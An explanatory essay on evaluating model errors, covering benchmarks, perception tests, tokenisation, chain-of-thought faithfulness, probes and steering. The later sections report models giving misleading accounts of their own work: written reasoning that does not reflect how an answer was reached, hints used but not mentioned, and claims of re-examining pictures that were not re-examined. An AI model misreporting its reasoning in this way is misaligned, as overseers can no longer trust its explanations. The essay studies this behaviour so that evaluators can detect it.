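Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing suppresses it. That is probably true of the cases they asked about again, but it adds little, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. Wu and colleagues did not ask again about the more doubtful cases, in which a model planned the whole job without objecting. For DeepSeek-R1, the experiment therefore provides no evidence about roughly four-fifths of the failures.

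### When the hint supplies the answer

Recovery after a hint is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the hint may supply the awareness of a problem that it is meant to reveal. A model told that one premise is impossible only has to search a short text for the oddest claim, without first noticing that anything is wrong. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 recovered in 95.5% of cases when told that there was a problem but in only 60.1% when told that there might be one.

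The question about the statement alone may give away even more, though it seems cleaner. Wu and colleagues define each item's central statement as a sentence describing the impossibility, such as "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water". If the question contains such a sentence, a model can pass by agreeing with it. The experiment also had no feasible statements for comparison, so a model that called everything impossible would have counted as recovering in every case.

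A right answer to a leading question is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows an open funnel cannot carry sand. A model that knows this will answer correctly 95% of the time, but the question is so leading that a model that doesn't know would also answer correctly 90% of the time. A right answer then raises the probability that the model knows from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

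Now suppose the evaluator asks neutrally, in separate conversations, whether a worker could carry sand in an open funnel and in a bucket. A model that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time, while a model that knows will do so about 90% of the time. One correct pair raises the probability that the model knows to 78%, and three correct pairs raise it to about 98%. A model that always says "impossible" fails every pair.

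The car wash study has the same weakness in its follow-up question. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking, the experimenter asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. With no other instructions, the model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. But the question points to the mistake, and *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* acknowledges that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test. STAR provides better evidence because it names no objects or obstacles. In general, the less a prompt says about the problem, the more a correct answer shows about what the model already knew.

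A general prompt also helped much less on SaliTrap than the specific ones. Wu and colleagues reran all 1,145 items on two models, instructing them to first check whether the tools and conditions met the physical requirements of the task. GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of GLM-5.1's responses that never mentioned the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, so most of its remaining failures must have been responses that mentioned the problem late or went on with the plan anyway.

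Requiring the model to state first whether the task was feasible worked less well, with 43.8% for GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model wrote this sentence only to satisfy the format and then ignored it. SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so these gains may come with more false alarms on ordinary requests. An evaluator could check by adding tasks that look odd but are possible, such as carrying sand in a funnel with its outlet taped shut.

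Showing that a model has knowledge it doesn't use therefore requires three results. First, the model must repeatedly fail the full task. Second, it must answer neutral questions about the missing piece correctly and give the opposite answer when the facts are reversed. Third, it must succeed at the full task when a prompt makes it check without mentioning the missing piece. On the car wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets the first and third conditions. The SaliTrap experiment falls short on the second. Even all three results would not settle the philosophical question of whether the model believes what it fails to use.

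### Solving a problem but missing a flaw in someone else's solution

A model's success on one part of a task can also mislead us about another part that needs a different ability. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well nine models solve mathematics problems with how well they mark other people's solutions. The problems came mostly from GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections. The researchers kept each solution's final answer correct but spoiled the reasoning by leaving out a fact that the problem needs, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. A marker should give such a solution less than the full three points.

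All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but were much worse at recognising the spoiled solutions as flawed. OpenAI's o1 recognised only 25.2% of them and GPT-5 only 51.6%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. The models gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and took marks off at least 97.4% of those with a wrong answer, so they were not simply lenient or careless markers. These controls make the study more informative than the SaliTrap re-questioning, because a model could not do well on all three sets by always giving the same verdict.

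In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution puts the number of trucks at 20, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with the reasoning behind t + 2t = 60, an equation that does not appear in the solution.

Sun and colleagues think that the models judge the reasoning by whether the final answer is correct. As evidence, they took spoiled solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the bad reasoning unchanged. The models then reversed their verdicts in 50.5 to 87.3% of cases. An evaluator can run the same test on any model by editing the text, without access to the model's internal activity.

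Solving the toy problem shows only that a model can find one good way to reach the answer. To mark a solution, it must also decide how large a gap in someone else's argument counts as a flaw, and it may lack that ability or apply a different standard. Its marking errors therefore don't show that it has knowledge it fails to use. Most models caught circular arguments, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did badly when a step was missing. People also did little better than chance on missing steps. The instructions classed such gaps as flaws and included six marked examples, but some of these errors may still be disagreements about what a complete solution requires.

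The human participants' scores on the two tasks differed much less than the models' did. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. Their problems all came from the easier GSM8K collection, while the models were also tested on MATH, where their marking was less accurate. The 74.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the models' overall scores. The drop from solving to marking is a more reliable comparison, because for most models it was many times larger than the 6 points seen in people.

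The result limits what an evaluator can infer from breaking up a question. If a model fails to correct a user's bad argument but can solve the same problem without that argument present, this does not prove that it detected the flaw and didn't mention it. A better test is to ask the model about the suspect step, with the final answer removed, and to include sound steps among the flawed ones.

### What selection does to the error rates

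The error rates from *Humanity's First Exam* and SaliTrap do not describe ordinary use, because both benchmarks kept items that models had failed. Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question for *Humanity's First Exam* four times to each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

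Choosing benchmark questions because a model has failed them can greatly exaggerate its error rate. Suppose a model always answers 9,900 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and fails each of the other 100 on 30% of attempts. Its error rate in ordinary use is 0.3%. If a benchmark designer asks every question four times and keeps those with at least one failure, the benchmark will contain about 76 of the 100 difficult questions and none of the others. When asked these questions again, the model will be wrong 30% of the time, a hundred times its ordinary rate, even though the questions and errors are all real.

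SaliTrap's selection was stricter. When one of four strong models avoided a trap too easily, Wu and colleagues had another model rewrite the item to hide the trap better. They repeated the test on each surviving item five times and dropped the item if the most common result differed from the first, which removed many one-off slips. They then kept up to five items from each starting scenario, favouring those that had caused the worst failures. They say the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

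Selection can also distort comparisons between models. SaliTrap tests twelve models, including the four whose failures were used to select its items (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Those items may be harder for these four than for the other eight. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged and rewrote items while the benchmark was being built. It still came first, so any added difficulty from selection can't have been overwhelming. *Humanity's First Exam* has less of this problem at the top of its ranking because the models used to select its items date from before the summer of 2026 and are older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

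All 12 models failed the same 207 SaliTrap items, 18.1% of the total. These may be the hardest traps in the set, or the items or their scoring may be faulty. In the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, when a strong model always failed a question, the fault was usually in the question, the answer key or the grading. Someone should reread the 207 items before treating them as evidence about the models.

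Future versions of *Humanity's First Exam* will probably have the same bias. Rojas reports that DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December 2026, with prizes worth $50,000, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Such questions help to find weaknesses and test repairs, since a repair can be compared with the original prompt on the same items. But estimating how often people will meet these mistakes requires a random sample of the questions they ask.

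## Checking what the model perceived

If a task involves a picture or exact spelling, the evaluator should next check whether the model perceived the detail the answer depends on. One prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model could understand the task and still fail by misreading the words, picking the wrong letter or mistaking a colour. To tell these errors apart, the evaluator can type out the words and ask for the third letters, then point to one letter in the picture and ask for its colour.

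Perception errors make up much of the remaining error on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues report that 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The 73% depends partly on how many prompts include pictures, so it does not measure how much worse models are at seeing than at reading.

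### Letters hidden inside tokens

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4 receives the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The model looks up each token's number in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers it uses in its calculations. The lookup doesn't provide the token's spelling, so the model has to learn from its training text that "berry" has two r's. It has to learn this many times, because capitals, brackets and spaces change the tokens. Sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" involve 22 different tokens. Models also split words differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five.

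Leading models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that they could not count them "until recently". Rabe and colleagues agree that many models now get this question right, but found that recent ones still made mistakes on small variants, so an evaluator should choose a less famous word. Scores on *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes tasks about manipulating symbols, show that the best current models rarely fail simple prompts of any kind on a single try.

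Tokens are only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven older models on words of four to ten characters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but located its first occurrence only 65% of the time. Locating a letter was harder when it was in a long token. But the number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to counting accuracy (an average correlation of −0.05). The number of times the letter occurred mattered more (−0.31).

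These correlations cannot show what would happen if models received the letters, because every word in the test reached them as tokens. Rabe and colleagues tested this by training two small models on the same data and adding spelling information to one model's token vectors. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, and neither could spell a word backwards. Lacking spelling information therefore causes some errors, but a model that has it can still miscount letters.

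An evaluator can test for this by typing the word with a space between letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the original tokens were probably the problem. If it still fails, the result is less clear, because spaced-out words are longer and less like the text models learn from, as Uzan and Pinter point out. The evaluator can also ask the model to spell the word before counting. If this works, the model had already learned the spelling, so its first mistake is closer to a failure to use knowledge than to a failure of perception.

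### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Typically, it cuts a picture into square patches, and a network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. A projector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the question. In many models the encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot select the details needed to answer it.

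The encoder may lose a detail, or the language model may fail to use a detail that the encoder kept. An expectation, such as dogs having four legs, may also override what the picture shows. The following tests help tell these causes apart.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the relevant content in words | Still wrong | Perception is not the only problem |
| Ask again with a blank picture | Same wrong answer | The answer may not have depended on the picture |
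| Enlarge the detail, add space around it or resize the picture | Now right | The detail was hard to extract |
| Read the detail directly from the encoder's vectors | Readable | The encoder kept it, but the model did not use it |
| Show the same detail on an unfamiliar object | Now right | Expectation overrode the picture |

Reading the encoder requires access to the model's internal activity. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the final answer with what a simple classifier can extract at the encoder, the projector and the language model's output. The other tests need only ordinary access. Shrinking a picture can unexpectedly help, as in *SemVink* (2025), where models recognised hidden content only after the researchers had made the picture smaller.

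Asking the model what it saw is a poor substitute for these tests. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites two studies from 2026. In one, models described pictures that were not there. In the other, they said they had looked at a picture again when they had not.

### Simple shapes

In 2024, it looked as if the encoder might be losing the details. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven tasks with simple shapes, such as saying whether two circles overlap or which letter in a word has a ring around it. The models averaged 58%, against 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test any.

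The models did fairly well on the two circles (87%) but could not reliably count how many times two lines crossed (57%). Most improved when the researchers put more space between the shapes, and some then scored close to 100%. This suggests they understood the questions and had trouble with fine detail.

But the title is misleading. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the encoder vectors of two small open models, and the classifiers solved the circle and line-crossing tasks at least 99.47% of the time, so those encoders had kept the information needed for the tasks. The researchers could not check this for the four leading models, whose internal activity is not public.

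Some encoders lose more information than others. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used encoder vectors to match points between two photographs of the same scene. This worked 82% of the time with DINOv2 but only 53% with CLIP, an encoder common in vision-language models. A poor result does not prove that the information is gone, because it may be in a form that the researchers' method cannot read. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, deliberately weakened visual vectors and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

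### Details that the model keeps but does not use

Fu and colleagues then compared the encoders with complete models built on them. For most tasks, the encoder's answer was the option whose vector was most similar to that of the reference point or picture. They gave the complete model the same problem as a multiple-choice question, once with the picture and once with a blank one. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

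| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Match points in two photographs of a scene | 25% | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Say which object is nearer | 50% | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41% | 16% | 15% |
| Match styles of painting | 50% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
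| Find the odd object out | 25–33% | 60% | 32% | 31% |

The picture barely helped the complete model, which did better without it on the first two tasks. Some scores are lower than guessing should produce, so the model may have favoured letters that were seldom right, or some of its answers may have been unusable.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the complete model. In the matching tasks, the researchers gave the encoder method the locations of the marked points, while the complete model faced the auxiliary demands of finding the labels in the picture and understanding the question. When Fu and colleagues trained the language model further on each task, its attention to the marked points increased, so finding them may have been part of the difficulty.

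Their other experiments still suggest that the problem lies in the language model. The visual information remained readable in nearly all of its layers, so the projector had not destroyed it. Optimising the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. Further training of the language model usually improved accuracy more than the same amount of training for the encoder or the projector. These were small open models, most of them built on a language model from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's leading models.

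In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect that the gap arises because models compare things by naming them and so have trouble with things that have no name. They asked newer open models to find a matching shape or face among four options. Some were familiar, such as star shapes and celebrities' faces, while others were random squiggles and computer-generated faces. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

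| Item to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Read from internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The squiggle results support this explanation well. The vectors contained enough information to match 86% of the squiggles, but the model matched only 57%, and written reasoning lowered its accuracy, apparently because the reasoning relied on inaccurate descriptions. The face results support the explanation less well. Unknown faces were harder to tell apart even from the vectors, and the gap between the vectors and the model's best answer was about the same as for celebrities (8.4 and 7.6 points). Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes improved their accuracy, and training them directly on the matching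 task improved it more.

This may help explain why extra reasoning did little for the visual prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. If a model has described a picture wrongly, further reasoning from that description will not correct it. But reasoning did help when Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to compare simple figures, such as two lines, that differed by 10%. The model was right 77% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it.

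### Expectations that override the picture

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly for 1% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. Their average accuracy was 17% across seven kinds of picture, including logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a piece missing.

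The models scored 100% on a sample of unaltered pictures. This shows they had learned the usual number of legs, but not that they could count them, since a model can answer that a normal dog has four legs without using the picture.

The wrong answers are better evidence, because roughly nine in ten of them gave the usual number (about 76% of all answers). If the models had simply been unable to see the legs clearly, their answers should have been more scattered. Accuracy also rose by 21 points when the researchers removed the background, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the picture. Both changes suggest the models were relying on expectation. But most answers were still wrong without the background, so poor perception may also have contributed.

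Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found the same kind of error with ordinary pictures that resemble famous illusions. Ullman made look-alikes of ten illusions with the trick removed, including two lines of obviously different lengths and a plain duck in place of the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these look-alikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began "In the following visual illusion". The result with that prompt is weaker evidence about perception, because a cooperative listener who hears that a picture is an illusion will look for one. Ten look-alikes are also too few to give a reliable error rate.

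Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, used controls to separate errors caused by expectation from errors caused by poor perception. They tested 27 illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. In the altered versions, the two inner circles differed in size, and the controls left out the surrounding circles. A model scored only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly.

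| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% |

GPT-5 missed many real differences in the plain controls and nearly all of them when the figure looked like a famous illusion. Expectation probably explains most of that further 48-point drop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did just as badly on the altered controls, which suggests that it had trouble seeing the differences at all.

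Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on altered size illusions, which the researchers take as a sign that it could see the differences, but fell by 84 points on the originals. A model that had just switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would show the same pattern, so the instruction may not have made GPT-5 look more carefully. An evaluator who tries such a prompt should include pictures for which the original answer was right.

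### When a visual error is not a false belief

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, even though she no longer believes they are. She will say they are the same length, bet on it, and cut two equal pieces of wood to match them. Her visual system produces the appearance regardless of what she knows about the lines.

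Watanabe looked for the same separation in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, using new drawings of 25 illusions. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for other illusions. The illusory answers returned when the question was which line *looks* longer, even if the prompt stated that the lines were equal. With that statement in the prompt and reasoning switched on, 87% of Sonnet's answers were illusory.

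That prompt ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invites the model to name a line, so Watanabe also reversed the features that cause each illusion. A model biased toward answering "top" would give the same answer after the reversal. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning chose the side predicted by the illusion in 85% of the answers that named a side. When the yes-or-no questions are also counted, its answers depended on the features that cause the illusion for 16 of the 25 figures.

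For other figures, the model seems to have recognised the drawing instead. The Ouchi pattern appears to move when people look at it. After Watanabe removed the feature that causes this effect, the models still answered that the pattern moved or shimmered at least 94% of the time. Ullman had described the same error in models released about two years earlier.

Sonnet may not see the lines as unequal in the way a person does. Watanabe acknowledges that it may instead have learned how people describe such figures. Either way, Sonnet answers correctly when asked about length, so "the top line looks longer" does not show a false belief about length, and marking it wrong would be a scoring error.

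In Watanabe's illusions of length and size, however, the lines or shapes were always equal, so a model could answer the factual question from memory. The drawings with a real difference left out the features that cause the illusion. An evaluator should use figures that have both a real difference and those features, as the altered figures in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* do, and ask which line is actually longer. If the model answers correctly, still reports the illusion when asked how the lines look, and uses the true lengths in later tasks, it is like the person who has measured the lines.

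By contrast, a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs gives a false answer, because the question is about the actual number of legs. Its general belief that dogs have four legs is true, so the false belief, if there is one, is only about this dog. People can also form such beliefs when they glance at a picture and assume the rest, but they usually correct themselves when they look again.

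The models Vo and colleagues tested made similar errors when asked to count the legs and when asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" On the dispositional account, that consistency is some evidence of belief. Stronger evidence would come from questions that depend on the number without asking for it, such as how many socks a five-legged dog needs to cover all its feet. A model that also answers "four" to this question is treating the dog as four-legged. If it answers "five", or counts the legs correctly once the background is removed, its first answer looks more like a habitual response to pictures of dogs. On the representational account, the evaluator would also need to know whether the model's internal activity registered the fifth leg and whether this affected the answer.

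## Evidence from written reasoning and internal states

Most of the checks described so far use only the model's answers. If an error remains after those checks, an evaluator can also examine the reasoning the model wrote, the probabilities it gave to other answers and the activity inside the network. Each of these can suggest why the model went wrong, but it can also mislead. Many companies withhold both the probabilities and the weights.

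### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often shows where an error occurred, such as a misread number or the extra bus that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added for no good reason. But a model may reach an answer first and then write an argument for it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary factual questions. They built 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so one answer must be yes and the other no. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs.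 In one of those runs, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, north of the equator, and the salt flat is in Argentina, south of it. But it also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors followed that leaning. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. An evaluator starts from a mistake, not a random question, so these low rates are a little too reassuring. Misleading reasoning is more common among mistakes than among questions in general,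 because every unfaithful pair contains a question that the model gets wrong at least half the time.

Changing the order of a question might also make a model recall different facts, in which case its reasoning would be mistaken but honest. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the direction of cause and effect. But in 18% of the unfaithful pairs, a typical model kept the facts the same and changed only its argument. Differences in recall cannot explain those pairs.

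Other experimenters plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models revealed the hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, and a 2026 study in which the faithfulness of 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Because the rates vary so much, an evaluator can't use a general rate to decide whether to trust a particular explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

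Written reasoning may be least informative on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. The gap was largest on questions that need only recall. On hard science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. When a model changed course in writing, there was also a large shift in its internal activity, so these changes deserve attention even on easy questions.

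An evaluator who can edit a model's written reasoning can test whether it affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same from the first sentence on, the model probably settled on it before writing the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement did not produce it. An evaluator can also restart the model several times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses such success rates to train its classifiers, but the rates are useful even without a classifier, because a sudden fall shows where the attempt went wrong.

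These tests need the original text, which evaluators often cannot get. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. When OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that anyone could read the chain of thought behind a famous proof, he was referring to a rewritten summary. A faulty step in a summary may not have been in the original. The evaluator can still paste a corrected version of the step into a new prompt and see whether the answer changes.

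### Answers and probabilities

A model's stated answer can also differ from the probabilities it assigns. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured both in six models that are now old. For example, a researcher can directly compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is more likely to come next. The direct comparison nearly always gave better results, as in Hu and Frank's later study. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the answers as its performance.

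That suggestion has not held up well for larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Asking the model was more accurate than comparing probabilities for models with at least 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for smaller ones. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that asking worked better when the task was to infer "not all" from "some". This is weaker evidence, because the study counted every "true" response as correct, which favours whichever method produces more "true" responses.

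The finding that the two methods disagree still holds. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose each method is right on 90% of the sentence pairs. By chance, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, so a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 82% + 0.25 × 18% = 86.5%. Both are then wrong on only 3.25% of pairs, so about two-thirds of the errors that one method finds disappear under the other.

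A false belief should affect the results of both methods, so an error that appears under only one is poor evidence of a false belief. GPT-OSS-120B's conflicting results on the car wash question may be an example. But neither method should be treated as the true measure of what the model knows. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

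### How a probe is trained

At each layer of the network, every token has a vector, called its activations or hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from these vectors without seeing the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains one to detect a model's own mistakes. The model first solves 100 mathematics problems, and the researchers save the vector h at the last token of its reasoning. They label each vector 1 if the final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and rescale the numbers so that every dimension has the same average and spread. A standard fitting method then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

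P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

If the vectors had two dimensions, with w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h = (1.2, 0.4), w·h would be 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 and the probe's estimated chance of an error would be 88%. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, so with 100 examples some weights will fit the labels by accident. The fitting method therefore penalises large weights. The researchers repeat the procedure for several layers, choose the layer whose probe best predicts the labels of examples left out of the fitting, and test that probe on new problems.

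In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), such probes, applied to the final layers, detected wrong arithmetic in written reasoning with 80 to 90% accuracy. Probes trained on bare sums reached up to 85% on school word problems, so they had learned more than the features of one kind of text.

But a model may not use the information that a probe detects. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) secretly inserted errors into the material that five models were reasoning about. Given one case with an error and one without, a probe on the models' activations gave the case with the error a higher score more than 98% of the time. Yet the probe's output did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left the probe just as accurate, while the models' accuracy on the corrupted cases fell to 1.2%. The subtitle of *Hidden Error Awareness in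 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* likewise calls its signal "diagnostic, not causal". A classifier can pick up a trace of an error that plays no part in the model's own computation, so it would be wrong to say that these models knew about the errors and ignored them.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers test whether information inside a model affects its behaviour by changing the activations and seeing how the answer changes. One method, patching, copies activations from one run into another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) copied activations from a run in which the model chose the larger of 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3. The copied activations therefore encoded "the first number is larger" rather than the number 60.

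Another method, steering, needs a vector for the concept in question. The researcher averages the activations for examples with the property, averages those for examples without it, and subtracts:

v = mean(with) − mean(without).

Adding v to the activations at one layer should make the model treat a new example as having the property, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Since a large enough change in any direction may disrupt the output, a good experiment also includes unrelated vectors for comparison.

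Interventions and related methods can sometimes locate the fault. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the activations contained the right count until one component of the network, triggered by the format of the prompt, replaced it with a fixed wrong number. This is clear evidence that the model had the right count but did not use it, although the researchers traced the fault on only one prompt per condition.

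### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. People tend to confuse validity with truth, and so do language models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, investigated why in ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, and asked the models whether each was valid. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B.

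| Argument | Example | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | 67.5% | 86.6% |
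| Invalid, false conclusion | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect is how much better the model does, on average, when truth and validity agree than when they conflict. For immediate answers it is ((100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5))/2, or about 35 percentage points. Written reasoning reduces it to about 9.5 points.

The researchers then computed two steering vectors at each layer. One was the difference between arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and the other was the difference between statements it called true and those it called false. They used the model's own answers as labels, including the wrong ones, to capture how the model judged them. In the later layers, each vector could reverse nearly all of the model's judgements on the task it came from.

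The validity and truth vectors also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models examined most closely. The similarity between validity and two unrelated distinctions (harmless or harmful, broader or narrower term) was between −0.17 and 0.13. The truth vector could also reverse judgements of validity, and vice versa. In nine of the ten models, this worked in at least one layer for more than 75% of examples.

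These results show that the overlap can affect answers, though perhaps not for the reason Bertolazzi and colleagues give. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so their vectors may share a general direction for approval. The comparison concepts do not rule this out, because "broader term" doesn't express approval and "harmless" expresses it weakly at best. Testing "grammatical" against "ungrammatical" would help show whether the vectors share such a direction.

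The overlap also cannot be the whole cause. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But at the same level of similarity, it was 19 points larger when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the overlap.

Finally, the researchers tried to separate truth from validity. They subtracted the average activations during the truth task from those during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true.

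Qwen3-14B had better reported results, with its content effect falling from 21.3 to 4.3 points and its accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7%. However, the paper also gives 96.7% as the model's accuracy with written reasoning, while an appendix gives 98.5% for the same measure, so one of these figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer and the multiplier by comparing results, so the reported results may be better than the method would achieve on new arguments.

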